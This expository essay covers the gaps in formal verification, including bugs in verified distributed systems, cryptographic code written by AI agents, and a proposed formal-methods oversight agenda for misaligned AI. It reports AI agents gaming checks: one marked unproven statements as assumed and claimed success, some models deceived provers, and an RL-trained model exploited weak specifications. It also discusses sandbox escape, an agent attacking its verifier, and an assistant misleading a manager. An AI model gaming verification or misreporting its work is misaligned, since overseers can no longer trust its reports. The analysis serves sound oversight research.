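Fonseca and colleagues searched verified systems for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. In one year of bug reports from four unverified systems, 12 of the 555 bugs they sampled were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. But distributed protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so finding no protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked. A mistake in proved code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake that hides it.

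Experts wrote those three systems, but *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a subset of Ada with an automatic prover. The software has 77,700 lines of code and includes encryption, SSH and TLS 1.3. The prover proved all 49,280 statements it had to check, yet the software still contained serious defects.

The number of proved statements is a poor measure of what the proofs cover. The proofs show that some components, such as the AES encryption code, compute the right function, but for most of the others, including SSH, they show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array.

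### Properties that nobody specified

When two computers connect through SSH, they agree on a secret K and derive their encryption keys from it. The standard requires each key to be a hash of K, a value H from the handshake, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session number, in that order. The agent's code swapped H and X. Neither order causes a run-time error, so every proof succeeded. The handshake also succeeded because it doesn't use these keys. The mistake appeared only when Philipp's program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. If both computers had run the agent's code, they would have derived the same wrong keys, and the test would have passed.

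Another defect was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The agent's code always packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. That version had passed its *known-answer tests*, which compare a program's output with published results, but the tests for the larger versions found the error. The proofs for FrodoKEM cover only run-time errors, so nobody had specified the encoding. Philipp describes this, less accurately, as a correct proof of a wrong specification.

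A network can deliver the same request twice. IronFleet's server correctly ignored duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and Dafny still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour didn't include it. A company could similarly misunderstand what the invoice-paying assistant's specification covers, since a program that pays every invoice twice can still obey the rule "no payment exceeds 500 euros".

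*Negative testing* can find such gaps by deliberately damaging the program and running the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification probably omits something. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly changes conditions, skips updates and deletes statements. It needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to rediscover IronFleet's gap, depending on the function it modified. Moon and Varshney's discrimination gate uses the same idea. But this method can't reveal a requirement missing from both the program and the specification, such as the correct order of H and X.

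Another method is to prove consequences of the specification and check whether they make sense. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request to increase the counter could leave it at any value. A reader is more likely to notice this absurd result than a missing condition in a long specification.

The second specification bug was an assertion in an example program for Chapar. In the program, one client uploads a photo and then publishes a post about it, and another client that sees the post should also see the photo. The assertion was supposed to check that the photo was there, but it checked that the post wasn't empty. Because it ran only if the post contained the word "Uploaded", it was always true, like Moon and Varshney's rule about an empty list.

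### Wrong assumptions about the network and the disk

Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Fonseca and colleagues constructed this sequence:

1. Client A sets an entry to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" in another entry.
3. The network delivers A's first update again, and the server changes the first entry back to "NA".
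4. Client C reads "Reply", but finds "NA" where the request should be.

C sees an effect without its cause, which Chapar guarantees will not happen. The proof is still correct for a network that delivers each message once.

In Verdi, when a server restarted and couldn't open its backup file, it assumed that no backup existed. But opening a file can also fail for a temporary reason, such as too many open files. In that case, the server answered clients as if the earlier operations had never happened.

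Fuzzing can find such errors if it targets the environment instead of the program's inputs. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that sits between a program and the operating system. It reorders and duplicates messages, interrupts disk writes, and returns errors that the operating system could return. Together with their other tests, it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests skip the proved code and concentrate on the code that connects it to everything else, which is typically a few hundred lines.

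A company could test its assistant's payment tool with a simulated bank that loses some orders, executes others twice and confirms some late.

### Translating the proved program into running code

One of Verdi's crashes came from code that Coq had generated from a proved function. The function lists the log entries another server has missed. Its OCaml version calls itself once for each entry, using more stack memory each time. When a server recovered after missing more than 500,000 requests, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The recovering server could then crash the next leader in the same way and eventually bring down the whole system. The proof didn't cover how much stack memory the OCaml code uses.

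The testing tools missed this bug. Fonseca and colleagues suggest measuring the memory use of proved components during tests and comparing it with what the developers expect. Proofs about memory limits exist for simpler programs, but it is unclear how to apply them to distributed systems.

Compilers add another unproved step. Philipp's programs go through an ordinary Ada compiler, so a compiler bug could break a guarantee that holds for the source code. A verified compiler reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An earlier study cited by Fonseca and colleagues tested eleven compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in the verified compiler CompCert.

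Some teams prove a design correct and then write the program by hand, which leaves the translation from design to program unproved. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* says that such a program is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions about the design. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues' results support it. The available remedy is differential testing, which AWS uses for Cedar.

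### Effects outside the proof and the monitor

An encryption program can compute the right result and still reveal its key through how long it takes to run. A proof about results doesn't cover this, so Philipp added two tools that look for timing that depends on secrets. The agent had to revise its code until it passed both. These tools are tests, so they can miss a leak that they don't trigger.

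An agent's tools can also have combined effects that nobody considered when approving each tool. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, an agenda for auditing AI systems with formal methods, gives the example of `curl`, `man` and `cat`, common commands that fetch web pages, show manuals and print files. Together they might let an agent do something its owner never intended, such as communicate with other agents. The agenda proposes research into when a set of permissions gives an agent such an ability.

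Until such a theory exists, the usual protection is a sandbox, which may also have bugs. The agenda suggests having people or agents try to break out of the sandbox and then fixing whatever they exploit, much as Sistla and colleagues did with Tether.

### Tools that report success without a proof

IronFleet's build tool ran Dafny on each file and searched its output for errors. Dafny first printed a summary with the number of errors and then, if the prover had crashed, a separate message. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, which didn't count a crash as an error. When the prover crashed, the tool therefore reported success and built the program, even if the program contained the statement "false is true".

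IronFleet's distribution triggered this bug because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover couldn't start. The verifier also reported no errors when a user interrupted it on Linux or macOS. Both false reports came from code around the prover, not from its reasoning. A simple precaution is to test the whole installation on a program that must fail verification, using the machine that builds the final software.

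A language model that writes proofs may also find ways to avoid proving things. In Philipp's first attempt at the encryption scheme ML-KEM, the agent marked statements it couldn't prove with `pragma Assume`, which tells the prover to accept them without proof, and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp banned this use of the command. The agent then used a different setting to exclude many parts of the code from verification. That setting can't be banned automatically, because code that handles network connections needs it, so someone has to review each exception.

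This matters most for designs like the Airlock, where the untrusted agent supplies every proof. The Airlock must reject proofs that add their own assumptions. A second, independently written proof checker can guard against bugs in the first by examining the same proof, so an agent would have to get an invalid proof past both. The formal oversight agenda also describes early attempts to find bugs in Lean by fuzzing it for proofs of "false".

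### How well language models write specifications

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested six language models on 164 short programming problems. Each model received a description and a correct Python program, and wrote a specification in Rocq. The researchers then checked the specification on individual examples:

- For each correct pair of input and output, a language model tried to prove that the specification accepts it. There were about 756 such pairs per problem.
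- For each of ten wrong pairs, which came from deliberately damaged programs, the model judged whether the specification accepts it and, if so, tried to prove that. A successful proof meant that the specification was too permissive.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28.05 percent of the problems, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.22 percent. These figures probably underestimate the models. Yang and colleagues also had experts write a specification for every problem, and Gemini could prove all the correct examples for only 30.49 percent of these specifications. Gemini's own specifications did almost as well as the experts', so many of the failures may be failures to find a proof. A clearer weakness is that 22 percent of Gemini's specifications didn't compile.

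These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the task was also easier than writing rules for an agent, because each model had access to a correct program, which a company writing a payment policy does not have.

*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) tested 15 open-source models on 630 C programs. Each program contained a condition to prove, and the model had to add the supporting specifications that the prover needed. Some models got past the prover by deceiving it or by ignoring constraints in the code. Excluding these cases lowered accuracy by about 20 percent. The most common remaining failure was a wrong loop invariant. The prover usually rejects a wrong invariant, so this error mostly wastes time. Choosing the wrong condition to prove is more dangerous, but the benchmark doesn't test for this because people had already chosen the conditions.

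### Training a model against weak specifications

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes training a small open-source model, Qwen2.5-7B, on programming tasks with Dafny specifications. The reward was 1 if Dafny verified the model's program, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and 0 if the model changed the specification or switched verification off. During training, the average reward on 265 tasks that weren't used for training rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

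Part of this increase came from weak specifications. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only requirement was:

`ensures result >= 0`

For the cowbell task, the model wrote a useless program that returned 0 for every input, and Dafny correctly verified it. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function. The farm program is correct, so this flaw affects what the model learns more than what the program does.

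Claude Opus 4.5 then rated a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, and 1,149 remained after those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications were dropped. In a new training run, the reward peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. The new tasks were also harder, so the difference from the first run doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from weak specifications. The diagnosis itself relies on only five tasks whose programs were recorded throughout training. Still, training on the filtered tasks produced real progress once the model could revise its programs after seeing Dafny's error messages, and the share that Dafny verified rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

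Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, so the model could learn to exploit the weak specifications without understanding that they were weak. In the same way, an assistant trained to settle as many invoices as possible under the rule "no payment exceeds 500 euros" might learn to split an invoice for 1,500 euros into three payments. A proof that the monitor enforces the rule wouldn't prevent this. The company would have to think of adding a rule about the total paid for each invoice.

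### Cheaper proofs and the cost of deciding what to prove

In *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, the developers of F* report that agents have written large verified programs since late 2025. These include a memory manager that can replace OCaml 4.14.0's and a TLS 1.3 implementation that exchanges data with OpenSSL. Each has more than 100,000 lines of code and proofs.

Philipp estimates that agents reduced the time people spend on verification by a factor of 20 to 40. For FrodoKEM, a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof, while supervising the agent took about six hours. This is a single comparison, and it covers only the absence of run-time errors. The agent's version also had the encoding mistake, which the known-answer tests revealed.

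Once a reliable checker has accepted a proof, people can skip the proof but still need to read the specification. The F* developers warn that agents can produce far more software than people can review, and that somebody still has to check whether "what is proven matches what is intended." To keep the result understandable, they advise people to design the system's main abstractions.

*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. This is a strong argument against trying to prove that an assistant does everything correctly, but a weaker one against the monitors in the earlier sections, because their rules only have to exclude certain actions. For example, the rule "The payments in one run never add up to more than 5,000 euros" is much shorter than the assistant's code. But a short list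 of prohibitions can easily omit cases such as split or duplicate payments.

Philipp suggests that standards organisations publish formal specifications alongside their written standards, so that a verifier would reject mistakes like the swapped SSH fields. He also proposes having several agents write programs and tests independently from the same standard, because an agent that writes both can make the same mistake in each. These ideas suit encryption, where a detailed standard exists. No standard defines which invoices a company should pay, so its managers have to decide that.

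### The dispute over formal oversight of AI

Max von Hippel and Quinn Dougherty, among others, argue that formal methods should be central to controlling powerful AI. The formal oversight agenda starts from the possibility that useful AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. People would then need to audit the systems' work without trusting them. Formal verification has two advantages here. First, the guarantee doesn't depend on the model, because it concerns only the restrictions around it. Second, if a safety rule can be stated formally, its enforcement is as reliable as the formal method, whereas another language model acting as judge has an error rate that somebody must estimate.

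The agenda concedes that code can satisfy every stated rule and still be dangerous in a way that nobody specified, or that nobody can specify, such as by displaying text that harms its readers psychologically. It also concedes that a very capable model might attack the verifier, and that many tasks have nothing to do with code. On the last point it cites Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which raises the objection that the real world is much harder to describe than a system of symbols. The agenda adds that the programme will probably fail without much better tools for writing specifications, and that nobody has come close to building them.

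One reader replied that better tools would only move the problem, because formalisation splits the question "Is this safe?" into whether the program meets the specification, which a machine can check, and whether the specification describes the world correctly, which no proof inside the system can settle. The agenda's author agreed. Another reader asked whether the research might make misaligned agents better at programming. The author shared this concern but expects AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years anyway, and would rather have formal methods ready by then.

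Only the theorem is independent of the model, as in Moon and Varshney's framework. In the training study, even a small model found weak specifications when rewarded for satisfying them, and a more capable model would probably find subtler gaps.

Critics have their strongest argument when the harm depends on what a text means to its reader. The invoice-paying assistant could write to a manager that a supplier had changed its bank account, and the manager might believe it and approve a fraudulent payment. A formal rule can forbid all messages to managers, or require the new account number to match the supplier register, but it can't define "misleading" for every possible message. Advocates can answer that many serious harms still require an ordinary action, such as a transfer, a deletion or an upload, and that rules can restrict those actions without defining the harm. In this example, the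 monitor can refuse the fraudulent transfer whatever the manager believes, but it can't stop the manager from acting on the message outside the system, for example by phoning the bank.
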